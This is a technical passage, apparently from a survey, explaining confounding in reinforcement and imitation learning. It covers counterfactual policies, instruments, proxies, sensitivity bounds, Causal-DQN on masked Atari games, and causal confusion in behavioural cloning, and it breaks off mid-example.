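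The casino is a counterexample to the claim that learning from one's own actions prevents confounding if the gambler chooses the machines and records the results. The recorded win rate is 0.15 on each machine, but a gambler who played either one regardless of inclination would win at a rate of 0.30. The first step of the argument fails because the gambler learns online but does not observe the causes of their own choices.

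This seems a realistic description of people. Bareinboim and colleagues cite cognitive science research on how often people are unaware of the reasons for their decisions. Examples are harder to find for programs. One would be a robot that carries out the best plan it has found within a tenth of a second. Hot weather weakens its battery and also slows its processor, so the robot settles for simpler plans. Temperature is then a common cause of action and reward, even though the program never receives it as an input. An environment that predicts the agent's choice could also create such a link. But an engineer can find and record a processor's temperature more easily than a gambler can discover an unconscious habit, so Schulte and Poupart's doubt is reasonable as a default for software.

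### Counterfactual policies

The idea is more promising where a program works with a person, because the person often does respond to things the program cannot observe. Bareinboim and colleagues define a counterfactual policy as a rule π(a | x′) that picks the executed action a after seeing the intended action x′. The intention may come from a human operator. The expected reward of the policy is:

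Σ_{x′} P(x′) Σ_a π(a | x′) E[Y_a | X = x′]

They prove that the best counterfactual policy is never worse than the best policy that ignores intentions, because a counterfactual policy can also ignore them. The two are equally good when there is no hidden confounding.

The theorem compares the best policies without accounting for the learning needed to find them. An agent with ten actions has ten average payouts to learn if it ignores intentions and 100 if it uses them. If the intentions turn out to be uninformative, the agent has divided its data into smaller groups without any benefit. This was one of the reviewers' concerns.

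To handle several decisions in a row, Bareinboim and colleagues treat the state and the agent's intended action together as a larger state. They show that the Markov assumption still holds in their model, so the Bellman equation applies and standard algorithms can find the best policy. In one of their examples, a store manager decides whether to restock. They chose the numbers so that carrying out the manager's intended decision gives an expected reward of 0.1 per step and reversing it gives 0.9. In a simulation with ten steps per episode, an algorithm that used the manager's intentions learned the best policy. When the same algorithm ran without them, its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes.

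A manager who is nearly always wrong is an extreme case. The more natural use of a counterfactual policy may be to defer to a person who knows more. For example, the caretaker's wish to stop the can robot is evidence of a wet floor. In the example above, a robot that asks the caretaker before each search and follows the answer earns 1.6 on average, compared with 1.0 if it always searches unsupervised.

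But the person then has to remain available. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and optimality. They propose hybrid policies that first use the current state to determine whether to consult the person. The designer limits how often the agent may do so. A self-driving car might ask for the driver's input during no more than 10% of the journey.

All of this requires recording the intention before the action, and people change their minds. A gambler may lean towards M1, then M2, then M1 again. Bareinboim and colleagues use the final choice, which the gambler would have carried out if not interrupted. That choice must be made in the same way as the choices in the observational data, or the payout rates from free play will not apply. For example, a gambler who has read about the greedy casino may already have adjusted for the trick before the experimenter interrupts.

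Later research examines which other counterfactual quantities an experiment can measure directly. In some systems, an experimenter can give different mechanisms different versions of the same input. In a hiring experiment, for example, the recruiter might see a changed name on an application while the background check uses the real one. Raghavan and Bareinboim studied this kind of counterfactual randomization in 2025, and Park and Lee (2026) build it into a bandit problem in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*. Because it makes many more actions available, they use the causal graph to discard those that are redundant or cannot be the best, while keeping at least one optimal action.

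Park and Lee state what the experimenter must be able to do, because a counterfactual can be well defined mathematically even if no available experiment can measure it. The casino rule works only if someone can step in between intention and action. No one can do this for the treatments in a hospital's old files, which list only what doctors actually gave.

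## Learning a policy from confounded data

A learner that has only records of confounded decisions can look for additional variables that let it estimate an action's effect indirectly. They identify a single value for the effect, but only if they have the right causal relations to the other variables. Alternatively, the learner can calculate the range of effects consistent with the records. This requires weaker assumptions, but the range may not show which action is best.

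### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that influences the action, shares no causes with the reward, and affects the reward only through the action.

Suppose a caretaker steers the can robot and chooses in each period between searching and waiting (all numbers here are invented). The office is busy half the time, but the log does not record when. A busy office yields two extra cans, and a search yields one extra can either way. The caretaker searches in 80% of busy periods and 20% of quiet ones. Periods with a search then average 2.6 cans and periods without one average 0.4, so searching appears to add 2.2 cans instead of one.

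Now suppose an app picks half of the periods at random and reminds the caretaker to search in them. With the reminder, the caretaker searches in every busy period and 60% of quiet ones. The share of periods with a search rises from 50% to 80%, and the average number of cans per period rises from 1.5 to 1.8. The reminder cannot make the office busier, so the extra 0.3 cans per period must come from the extra 0.3 searches, or one can per search.

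In general, if the hidden confounder changes the reward by the same amount whatever the action, each value z of the instrument gives an equation:

E[R | z] = Σ_a E[R | do(a)] P(a | z)

The unknowns are the interventional rewards, one for each action, so the instrument needs at least as many values as there are actions.

The method fails if the instrument affects the reward other than through the action. If the app also reminds the office workers, and they bring the robot an extra 0.3 cans per period, the estimate becomes 0.6/0.3 = 2 cans per search instead of 1. Dividing by 0.3, the instrument's effect on the action, more than triples any such effect on the reward, and the error is even larger if the instrument barely changes the action.

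The formula can also fail if the action's effect depends on the confounder. Schulte and Poupart's soccer player, for example, shoots from close range only when healthy and never scores when unhealthy. Suppose the coach tosses a coin in each of 400 close-range moments to decide whether to signal for a shot, and the player obeys half of the signals when unhealthy. The 200 moments with a signal produce 150 shots and 50 goals, and the 200 without one produce 100 shots and 50 goals. The extra 50 shots produce no goals, so the formula gives shooting an effect of zero. That is correct for the moments in which the signal caused the shot, but if the player were ordered to shoot in every close-range moment, a quarter of the shots would score.

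When there are several decisions in a row, each needs its own instrument, a source of outside variation that affects later states only through the action. Liao and colleagues use such instruments to recover the rewards and transitions of a confounded Markov decision process. Their method also requires a completeness condition, which ensures that the equations have only one solution.

### Proxies

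A proxy is a noisy measurement of the hidden confounder. Adjusting for one proxy usually removes only part of the confounding, but two can be enough to remove all of it if their errors are unrelated.

Suppose the soccer player sometimes departs from the usual rule and shoots in 90% of healthy close moments and 10% of unhealthy ones. In 2,000 close moments, half of them healthy, the player takes 900 healthy shots and 100 unhealthy ones and scores 450 goals. The scoring rate in the log is therefore 45%, but if the coach ordered a shot in every close moment, only 25% would still score. The coach has no health data but has two fitness readings, one from the morning and one from the match. Each reading is right 80% of the time, and neither affects the player's decisions or shots.

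| Morning reading | Shots with a good match reading | Shots with a poor match reading | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 580 | 160 | 360 |
| Poor | 160 | 100 | 90 |

The coach looks for two numbers, h(good) and h(poor), that account for the goals in both rows:

580 h(good) + 160 h(poor) = 360

160 h(good) + 100 h(poor) = 90

The solution is h(good) = 2/3 and h(poor) = −1/6. These values are weights that correct for errors in the match reading. They can't be scoring rates, because one is negative. The match reading is good in half of the 2,000 close moments, so the estimate for ordered shots is 0.5 × 2/3 − 0.5 × 1/6 = 25%, which is correct.

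Written generally, with v for the morning reading and w for the match reading, the method finds a function h that satisfies the first equation below and then uses it in the second:

E[R | v, a] = Σ_w h(w, a) P(w | v, a)

E[R | do(a)] = Σ_w h(w, a) P(w)

Liao and colleagues call such functions bridge functions. The calculation fails for the original player, who never shoots when unhealthy. Every recorded shot was taken when healthy, so the match reading is good for 80% of shots in both rows. The two equations are then multiples of each other and have no unique solution. Proxies make a record of the confounder unnecessary, but the data must still include shots taken when the player is unhealthy.

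Venkatesh and Malikopoulos apply the idea to sequences of decisions, using the previous and the current observation as the two proxies. Write O for all possible observations, o for a particular one, and P for probabilities in the log, arranged as matrices. The probability of reward r at step t under policy π is then:

Σ [π(a_0 | o_0) … π(a_t | o_t)] × P(r, o_t | O_{t−1}, a_t) × W_t × … × W_0

The sum runs over all recorded histories. After the initial step, each weight matrix is:

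W_k = P(O_k | O_{k−1}, a_k)⁻¹ × P(O_k, o_{k−1} | O_{k−2}, a_{k−1})

Inverting the matrix serves the same purpose as solving the two equations in the coach example. The inverse exists only if earlier observations carry enough information about the hidden part of the state. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos point out that this condition fails if the hidden part is drawn independently at every step, because past observations then carry no information about its current value.

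The method also requires an invertible matrix that links the full states to the observations. Only square matrices have inverses, so there must be as many possible observations as full states. The paper's simulated clinic has four recorded health states and two hidden risk levels, which makes eight full states but only four observations, so the condition as stated cannot hold there. The method still predicted the course of treatment better than a naive model from the second step onwards, but the learned policy's return was only about 1.4% higher. The method also corrects only the rewards and uses the transition probabilities from the log without correcting them.

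da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger gain, 65% more reward, for a proxy method on confounded tasks of their own design. But designers of a benchmark can supply a suitable proxy, while a hospital has to find one. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, object that the assumptions behind such methods are hard to verify in practice.

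Yu and colleagues instead assume that every hidden confounder either stays fixed for each patient or is shared by all patients at each time step, like the weather. With 1,000 patients and 50 steps, this leaves 1,050 sets of hidden values to estimate instead of 50,000, and a neural network can learn them along with the environment. The assumption rules out hidden changes in a single patient's condition, such as those a doctor notices at the bedside.

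### Bounds from the log alone

The original coach, who has no fitness readings, can still work out a range for how often the player would score if ordered to shoot every time. The log has 400 close moments, and the player shot in 200 of them and scored 100 times. Shots in the other 200 moments could have produced anywhere from 0 to 200 goals, so ordering a shot every time would produce between 100 and 300 goals, a scoring rate between 1/4 and 3/4.

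The same calculation works for any action a whose reward lies between r_min and r_max:

P(a) E[R | a] + P(not a) r_min ≤ E[R | do(a)] ≤ P(a) E[R | a] + P(not a) r_max

The coach's naive estimate of 1/2 lies in the middle of the range, because the coach assumes that the shots the player didn't take would have gone in as often as the recorded ones. The true value of 1/4 lies at the bottom, because all of those untaken shots would have missed. More seasons of data would not narrow the range, because its width depends on how often the player does something other than shoot.

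Namkoong and colleagues trace such bounds to a 1990 paper by Manski and object that they are too conservative to show which of two actions is better. If the player passes in the other 200 moments and, as before, a pass leads to a goal one time in three, the bounds for always passing are 1/6 and 2/3, a range that overlaps with the one for shooting. With two actions, the ranges always overlap, because the moments missing from one action's record are those in which the player took the other.

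A cautious coach might order shooting because it has the higher lower bound, 1/4 compared with 1/6 for passing. Both bounds are valid, but passing is the better order. Choosing the action with the higher lower bound can therefore lead to the worse action, partly because an action's rarity in the log lowers its bound.

### Limiting the confounder's influence

The bounds narrow if the coach can rule out a very strong confounder. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a limit called the marginal sensitivity model. The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. With μ for the behaviour policy, s for the recorded state and u for the hidden confounder, the model requires:

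1/Γ ≤ odds of a under μ(a | s, u) ÷ odds of a under μ(a | s) ≤ Γ

The hidden confounder has no influence on the action if Γ = 1, and can at most double or halve the odds of the action if Γ = 2.

The player shoots in half of the close moments, so the odds of a shot are 1. With Γ = 2, the probability of a shot is between 1/3 and 2/3 whatever the player's health. Importance weighting gives each recorded shot a weight of one divided by that probability, which is between 1.5 and 3. The weights of the 200 shots must add up to 400, the total number of close moments. The lowest estimate gives each of the 100 goals a weight of 1.5 and each of the 100 misses a weight of 2.5, which makes 150 goals in 400 moments. Swapping the weights gives the highest estimate, 250 goals.

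| Limit Γ | Lowest scoring rate for ordered shots | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| No limit | 25% | 75% |

The tightness of the bounds also depends on how carefully the analyst calculates them. Without the requirement that the shots represent exactly 400 moments, every goal could have a weight of 3, and the upper bound for Γ = 2 would be 75%, no better than with no limit. *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) uses constraints of this kind to get tighter bounds than an older estimator under the same sensitivity model.

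If passing scores one time in three regardless of health, the table shows that shooting is better as long as Γ is below 3. Namkoong and colleagues call such a threshold the design sensitivity, meaning the amount of confounding at which a conclusion could change. Someone who knows how the decisions were made can judge whether Γ is below the threshold, but a wrong judgment can lead to a worse policy. Here the player always shoots when healthy and never otherwise, so no finite Γ describes this behaviour, and the true scoring rate for shooting, 25%, lies outside the bounds for every value of Γ in the table. A coach who believed that Γ was 2 would tell the player to shoot, and the team would score less often than by passing.

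With many decisions, the bounds can become useless even for a small Γ. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin toss determines whether an episode succeeds, and the actions have no effect. At every step, the coin also slightly influences which of two actions the behaviour policy takes. With Γ = 1.5 and ten steps, 88% of the episodes that always took the first action would succeed, compared with 12% of those that always took the second. The true success rate is 50% for both. Rawat concludes that when confounding can affect every decision, the bounds are uninformative for any realistic Γ after more than a few steps.

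A better estimator cannot fully solve this problem. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) computed bounds for Γ of 1.5, 2 and 10, and all of them moved further from the unconfounded value as the number of steps grew. These bounds become provably tight over long horizons, so the growing gap reflects the difficulty of the problem. Kallus and Zhou's bounds for endless tasks followed a similar pattern but were much looser.

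Namkoong and colleagues therefore study cases in which hidden information affects only one decision, at a known step. Their example is sepsis, where unrecorded illnesses may influence whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, while later treatment follows a protocol. They tested the method in a simulator with a true Γ of 5, comparing two policies that differ only in whether they start with antibiotics. Using their bounds, they could conclude that starting with antibiotics was better for any Γ up to 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a simpler method that multiplies or divides outcomes by Γ.

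That is a large improvement, but the simulator made the later decisions unconfounded by design. Doctors in intensive care may keep responding to things they do not record. If they do, assuming that only one decision is confounded would give false confidence.

### The causal Bellman equation

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do not limit the confounder's influence. They apply the assumption-free lower bound at every step and combine the steps with a modified Bellman equation. In this report's notation, it is:

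Q(s, a) = μ(a | s) × [r(s, a) + γ E[max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) | s, a]] + (1 − μ(a | s)) × [r_min + γ min_{s′} max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q is a lower bound on the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The first bracket covers the cases in which the behaviour policy took action a, and uses the average reward and next states from the log. The second covers the cases in which it took a different action. The effect a would have had in those cases is unknown, so the equation uses the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state.

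For a single decision, γ is 0 and the equation gives the coach's lower bound, 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4. For longer tasks, Li and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a unique solution if every action occurs in every state. The updates converge because each one shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions by at least the factor γ. Li and colleagues also prove that the solution never exceeds the true optimal value.

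The bound can be very low. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a good state and would earn nothing forever after entering a bad state. With γ = 0.99, staying in the good state is worth 100. If the behaviour policy takes the right action nine times in ten, the bound is calculated as if that action would have led to the bad state in the remaining cases. The lower bound is then 0.9/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 8.3.

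A low bound can still rank the actions usefully. Write G(s, a) for the first bracket and L for the second, which is the same for every action. The equation then becomes:

Q(s, a) = L + μ(a | s) × [G(s, a) − L]

An action ranks highly if it led to good results and the behaviour policy took it often. If several actions have similar results, the most common one ranks highest. This is sensible if the behaviour policy belongs to an expert, but the learner may end up mostly copying the expert.

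The causal Bellman equation assumes that the hidden confounder is redrawn at every step. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos's proxies fail in that case because they need a confounder that lasts. To choose between the two methods, the analyst needs to know how the confounder changes over time.

### Causal-DQN and the masked Atari games

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates action values from images. Li and colleagues' version, Causal-DQN, works as follows:

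1. An expert program, the demonstrator, plays the game, and the learner stores each state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer.
2. The learner draws a random batch from the buffer.
3. For the action that the demonstrator took, it sets the usual DQN target, the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state.
4. For every other action, it sets a worst-case target, r_min plus γ times the lowest value among a random sample of states.
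5. It adjusts the network to bring its estimates for all actions closer to these targets.

The algorithm doesn't need to estimate μ(a | s), because averaging over the samples gives the targets the right weights. If the demonstrator takes an action 70% of the time in some state, that action gets the usual target in 70% of the samples from that state and the worst-case target in the rest. The detailed version of the algorithm also occasionally takes a random action, which gives the learner some unconfounded data.

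The researchers confounded twelve Atari games by hiding parts of the screen from the learner but not from the demonstrator. Maps of which pixels influenced the demonstrator's choices helped them decide what to hide. In Pong, they covered the score and the opponent's paddle. In Boxing, they covered half of the arena, and in Gopher, they covered the tunnels the gopher moves through. In several other games, they covered only the score and remaining lives.

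In Pong, the demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and cannot return it. A learner that cannot see the opponent may conclude that shots to the centre are good in general.

Li and colleagues compared Causal-DQN with three baselines. One DQN learned from its own play on the masked screen, another learned from the demonstrator's play, and a third also learned from the demonstrator's play but had a memory (an LSTM network). Each trained for a million steps, and the table gives average scores over five runs.

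| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrator's play | DQN with memory | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 232 | 44 | 38 | 59 | 283 |
| Asterix | 3,081 | 650 | 429 | 479 | 2,587 |
| Boxing | 89 | −1 | −10 | −7 | 72 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 131 |
| ChopperCommand | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,116 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 486 | 7,327 |
| KungFuMaster | 35,400 | 12,416 | 13,674 | 6,526 | 44,196 |
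| MsPacman | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 787 | 1,748 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20 | 21 |
| Qbert | 4,421 | 323 | 209 | 254 | 4,459 |
| RoadRunner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 484 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 165 | 980 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 and the baselines averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. In Pong, Causal-DQN won by the largest possible margin, and the baselines lost by nearly as much. Causal-DQN followed the ball and learned to hit it into the corners, where the opponent could not reach it.

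The difference is large, but hidden confounding may not be the main reason for it. The DQN that learned from its own play had no hidden confounding in its data, yet it did as badly in Pong as the other baselines. Li and colleagues report that it begins to learn after about three million steps, so one million was too few. The two baselines that used the demonstrator's play had little data on actions the demonstrator avoided, and a standard DQN can badly overestimate the value of such actions even without hidden confounding. The causal Bellman equation penalises rare actions, so it would help with that problem too. The baselines do not include an offline method designed to handle rare actions or a program that copies the demonstrator.

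The results with a stronger demonstrator also suggest that Causal-DQN's scores depend partly on copying. Its scores rose in most games but averaged only 0.55 of the new demonstrator's level. In Boxing, it scored −17 because this demonstrator fought in the half of the arena that the learner could not see. When the researchers covered the other half instead, the score rose to 100. In Asterix, it scored 586, against the demonstrator's 250,182. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator varied its actions too much for a learner that always picks a single best action.

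### Guiding an online learner: the confounded Hopper

A loose bound does less damage if the agent can also learn from its own actions. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use confounded data only to speed up online learning. They reverse the causal Bellman equation to get an upper bound on the value of each state, by assuming the highest possible reward and the best next state wherever the log has no data. This bound, φ(s), then changes the reward that the agent receives during training:

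R′ = R + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

In potential-based reward shaping, the agent earns a bonus for moving to states that look more promising. Over an endless task, the discounted bonuses cancel except for −φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. A poor bound may therefore slow down learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

This protection matters because the practical algorithm no longer guarantees an upper bound. A robot's joints can move by any amount, so every exact action has zero probability, and the algorithm uses a probability density instead. It also searches for the best state only near the current one, because it cannot check every state.

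The main test uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Its full state consists of eleven numbers. Agents that could see all of them produced the offline data, and the new agent could not see the angle of the thigh joint. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, scores about 3,300 with the full state. Without the thigh angle, the average best scores were:

| Method | Score | Standard deviation |
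|---|---|---|
| Online learning without shaping | 1,450 | 1,123 |
| Shaping with values from conservative Q-learning | 1,096 | 481 |
| Shaping with a reward function learned by T-REX | 1,344 | 628 |
| Online learning with a memory | 2,432 | 1,067 |
| Shaping with the causal upper bound | 2,762 | 836 |

This comparison includes conservative Q-learning, an offline method that gives low values to rarely tried actions. The Atari study had no baseline of this kind. Shaping with conservative Q-learning made the agent perform worse than no shaping. This result is consistent with the view that caution about rare actions does not correct for confounding, but the scores vary widely and come from only three to five runs per method.

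Without the offline data, the agent's problem is partial observability rather than confounding, and a memory can help the agent infer the angle from earlier observations. Over 18 combinations of robot and missing inputs, causal shaping had the best average score in eight and the agent with a memory in five. In some of those five, the agent with a memory won by a wide margin. Without four of Hopper's velocity readings, it scored 3,468, compared with 1,442 for causal shaping. On the more complex Ant robot, it scored only 994 and 1,225 in the two tests. Causal shaping had the best score in the first, 3,389, but in the second it scored 2,963, compared with 3,750 for online learning without shaping. With four of Hopper's position readings missing, no method learned to hop.

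Juliani and colleagues also measured how strongly each missing Hopper input was related to future rewards, given the other inputs and the actions. Causal shaping helped more when this relation was stronger, except when the missing inputs were essential to the task. They take this as evidence that the method works better when confounding is stronger. But the measure does not include how much the behaviour policy relied on the input, so it may mostly reflect how useful the input is.

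### Does hiding an input create a confounder?

Both studies try to create confounding by hiding inputs, but this does not always work. The opponent's paddle in Pong is a confounder because it influences both the demonstrator's shots and their results. A score display may influence the demonstrator's choices, but it does not change where the ball goes, so hiding it does not create confounding.

In six of the Atari games, including Breakout, the mask covered only the score and remaining lives, so it probably caused little confounding. Yet the DQN that learned from the demonstrator's play scored 1 in Breakout, compared with 219 for the demonstrator. Something other than the mask must explain most of that failure. The demonstrator also had a memory and saw colours that the learner did not, but short training and the lack of data on rare actions seem more likely causes.

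Hidden inputs are a realistic source of confounding, as with the drone that cannot see tail lights. To answer doubts that hiding inputs creates confounding, Li and colleagues can point to their maps of what the demonstrator used. Juliani and colleagues report that, after they removed inputs, tests found confounding between the behaviour policy and the next state.

These checks support the claim that confounding was present, but they don't show how much of the baselines' failure it caused. A direct test would be to train the same learner on the same demonstrator's games twice, once with the mask and once without. If a standard DQN failed both times, the mask would not be the cause.

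## Copying another agent: actions as evidence and actions as interventions

In the masked Atari games, the record included the demonstrator's rewards as well as its actions. Imitation learning usually has no rewards to learn from, so the learner copies an expert's actions and relies on the expert being good at the task. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, estimates P(a | o), how often the expert takes action a when the learner observes o, and uses it as the learner's policy. A policy that matches these frequencies exactly can still do much worse than the expert.

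### Braking as often as the expert, at the wrong times

The drone in the earlier example films traffic but cannot see tail lights. In 100 moments that look identical from above (the numbers are invented), the car in front has its tail lights on in 30, and the driver brakes in exactly those 30. Because the clone cannot see the lights, it learns to brake at random 30% of the time.

| | Lights on (30 moments) | Lights off (70 moments) |
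|---|---|---|
| Expert brakes | 30 | 0 |
| Clone brakes, on average | 9 | 21 |

The expert and the clone both brake 30 times, but the clone misses 21 of the 30 moments when braking is necessary. Suppose each miss carries a penalty of 10 and each needless braking a penalty of 1. The expert's total penalty is 0 and the clone's is 231. Always braking would bring a total penalty of only 70, but nothing in the record suggests that policy, because the expert never follows it.

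*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) constructs a version in which the expert always earns a reward of 1. An exact clone earns 0.5 on average, and so does every other policy that uses only the drone's data.

### When cloning works anyway

Cloning is safe if the imitator observes everything that influenced the expert's choice. Schulte and Poupart apply the same test to offline learning when they ask whether the learner could carry out the behaviour policy itself.

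Zhang and colleagues also prove a weaker condition for an imitator that knows the causal graph but has no record of rewards. Some set of the variables the imitator may use must block every back-door path between the action and the reward. The imitator then copies the expert's action frequencies given those variables. If no such set exists, the graph alone cannot guarantee that any policy will match the expert.

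The tail lights violate the condition because they affect both the braking and the danger. If they influenced the driver but not the outcome, the clone could ignore them. It would brake at different moments from the expert, but those moments would be equally good.

Sometimes the imitator has to ignore a variable that it can observe. In one simulation based on highway recordings, the data also include when a car in the left lane brakes, which depends on the tail lights and the weather. The weather is not recorded and also affects the reward, while the tail lights in this version do not affect the reward directly. A clone that copies how the expert's speed varies with the left-lane car's braking makes its own speed depend on the weather, although the expert's speed did not. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the imitator's and the expert's reward distributions was 0.0018 for a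 clone that used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 for one that also used the left-lane car's braking.

If the condition fails, the actual frequencies may still help. In another of their examples, a hidden factor influences both the action and the reward, but the action affects the reward only through a recorded intermediate variable. The expert earns an average reward of 0.82 and takes one of two actions 82% of the time. A clone with the same action frequencies would average 0.70. By adjusting for the hidden factor's influence, a learner can work out that always taking the more common action would average 0.82, matching the expert.

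These examples involve one decision. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the same idea to long tasks. Its methods use a causal graph to choose suitable inputs, then learn a policy from the demonstrations. In the paper's confounded test environments, imitators that ignored the graph failed to learn meaningful behaviour, while the new methods sometimes surpassed the expert. The comparison assumes that someone has supplied a correct graph.

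Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, add a second kind of hidden confounder, noise that neither the expert nor the imitator observes. They use the earlier part of each episode as an instrument to correct for this noise.

### The brake light

An imitator can also fail when its observations include everything the expert used. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two neural networks that learn to drive by cloning. One receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on recorded data, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light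 is on.

The network may learn to rely on the light because the light can predict the driver's actions better than the pedestrian does. Suppose a record has 100 time steps, a pedestrian is in the road from step 41 to step 50, and the driver brakes in those ten steps. At each step, the light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" then agrees with the driver in 98 of the 100 steps, and fails only at steps 41 and 51. If the network recognises pedestrians correctly in 97% of images, the rule "brake when a pedestrian is recognised" agrees in only about 97 steps.

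On the road, a clone that follows the rule never brakes, because the light is off at first and stays off unless the clone brakes.

The brake light is not a confounder. It is a result of earlier braking, and it has no influence on what the driver does next. It predicts the next action because both have a common cause in the recent past:

light on ← earlier braking ← pedestrian earlier → pedestrian now → braking now

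The confounders here are the previous state and action, which influence both the light and the driver's next choice. They confound the relation between an input and an action, whereas the tail lights confound the relation between an action and its reward. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would not brake, which would show that the light does not cause braking.

More data can help with the brake light, but not with the missing tail lights. In the example above, step 41 is the only step with a pedestrian in the road and the light off. With enough such steps, a network could learn that the driver brakes for pedestrians whether or not the light is on. The clone trained on film that doesn't show the tail lights would still brake at random, however much film it had.

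### Experiments on causal confusion

De Haan and colleagues tested the problem on Hopper, three Atari games and MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must rock its way out of a valley. One version of each task added the expert's previous action to the observation, for example as a small number in the corner of the Atari screen. The other version added random noise instead or left the screen unchanged.

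Every clone predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly. Clones that did not see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action made better predictions on new expert data but earned less reward when it played.

The researchers added this misleading input on purpose, so the results don't show how common the problem is. De Haan and colleagues cite a more natural case, a driving study by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. One network in that study received the car's past positions and the other did not.

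| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on expert data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information again predicted the expert better but drove worse. Past positions reveal past actions, so this result fits the brake-light explanation, although Wang and colleagues did not test it.

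### Finding the real causes by intervention

De Haan and colleagues' remedy searches for the inputs that cause the expert's actions:

1. Describe each observation by n separate factors. For images, another neural network first compresses the picture into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train one policy network on the demonstrations while hiding a random subset of the factors each time. This gives a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of causes.
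3. Run some of these policies in the environment and record their returns, or ask the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree most.
4. Estimate how much each factor helps, and keep the set with the best estimated result.

On MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of episodes were enough to find the right causes and recover most of the lost performance. A competing method needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. In Pong, the search kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number showing the previous action.

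The search works less well when each input mixes several factors. Scrambling MountainCar's inputs in this way lowered the score after expert queries from −140 to −165. In the Atari games, expert queries did not help at all, and only running the policies worked. But that option requires returns, which pure imitation doesn't have, and it is not acceptable to test driving policies on a road by seeing which ones crash.

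*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recorded data, with no new trials, because it targets one known cause of failure, the tendency to repeat the previous action. The paper calls this the copycat problem.

### Robots with a memory

The problem persists in recent robot policies. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot by cloning on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key without opening the same one twice. They compared three policies. One saw only the current images, another also saw a series of past images, and the third saw the current images and a few key moments, such as the opening of a drawer, that a vision-language model had picked out.

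| Success rate | Current images | With past images | With key moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers | 11% | 0% | 33% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Replacing a mug | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 56% |

The robot did worse at two of the four tasks when given past images, although all four require memory. In the marshmallow task, it sometimes carried an empty gripper to the bowl and made the motion of dropping marshmallows, as if replaying a demonstration.

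Mark and colleagues blame poor coverage of possible histories. The demonstrations contain few failed grasps, so the robot's own mistakes soon produce a history unlike any in training. A simulated password task supports this explanation. They trained the network to track how many buttons it had pressed, which was the information it needed. Its count became more accurate on new expert demonstrations, but accuracy in the robot's own attempts fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. On the mug task, the policy with past images caught up with the best method once it had enough demonstrations, as one would expect if the necessary information is present but the data rarely separate real causes from misleading ones.

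Misleading cues can also come from the scene, not just from earlier actions. *CUPID* (2025) trained a robot to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally if not. In the demonstrations, the direction of the pull was correlated with the background colour. When the background was white, the robot often pulled horizontally even if this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised its success rate to 84%. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related failure in which robots packing fast food relied on how the table looked and lost track of which steps they had completed.

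### A prize, a frog and a model's own choice

A third problem appears when a model predicts a sequence of actions and observations, and then generates the actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box that contains it. The model learns from a record of the expert's choices and their results, but the record does not include what the expert knew.

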